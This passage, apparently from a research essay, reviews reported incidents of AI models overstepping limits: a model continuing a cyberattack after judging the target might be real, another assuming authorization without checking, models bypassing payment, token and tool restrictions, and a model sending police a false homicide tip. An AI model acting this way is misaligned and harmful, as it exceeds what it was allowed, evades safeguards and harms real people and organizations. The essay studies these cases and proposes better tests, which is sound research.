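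Anthropic then reran the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan, with extra evidence that the target was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. This is the best evidence in these studies of a model recognizing that a target might be real and proceeding anyway. A message stating outright that the system was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

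Reminders about the limits of the exercise also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder was its most recent input, but only 40 percent of the time when the same reminder came three turns earlier.

A different model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned that assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It apparently treated authorization as important but didn't check whether it had any.

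These incidents were rare. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The models were running without their usual safeguards and had been told to attack something. Many of the reruns also started from a transcript in which the model was already misbehaving, which may have encouraged it to continue. Newer models took harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, affecting real people and organizations.

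Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Instead of stopping, some models bypassed restrictions on data that required payment or a token, or limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The models must have detected these restrictions in some form to bypass them, but they may have treated them as technical obstacles rather than as signs that somebody would object.

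In another case, a model had to make up and carry out small tasks on random web pages. According to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other things, but "did not rule out form submissions." The model invented a tip about an unsolved homicide and sent it to the police, who say their system flagged it as spam. The list of forbidden actions covered some risky actions but missed others. Yet almost any current model, if asked, would say that people shouldn't send false tips to the police.

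### Questions nobody has written about

This evidence mostly suggests that models know a difference matters but don't connect that knowledge to the case at hand. There is good evidence that some models make the connection and proceed anyway, but it comes mainly from one model in an unusual setting. There is little evidence of models that don't know the difference matters.

That last finding is weaker than it looks, because the tests would rarely reveal such ignorance. Researchers can count a missed question only if they already know what the question was. Trinh and colleagues' annotators wrote their gaps in advance, and Huang and colleagues had a full set of rules to check against. So every difference in the tests was one that somebody had already thought of, and usually one that people have written about many times.

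None of these studies tests a case whose important features are absent from human writing. The logic puzzles about Alice are new, but what matters in them follows from stated rules. Zhang and colleagues' requests may combine values in new ways, but the values come from real conversations. Anthropic says that before the incidents, its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits. That situation was new to the tests, but people have written for decades about why breaking into other people's computers is wrong.

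Researchers could better test whether a model can recognize ambiguity on its own by withholding text from it. For example, they could train a model only on writing from before 1900, then tell it that surgeons have stopped a patient's heart for an operation and plan to restart it. Doctors have since redefined death, so the researchers could score the model's response. If the model asked whether the patient counted as dead, it would have found a question that wasn't in its training text.
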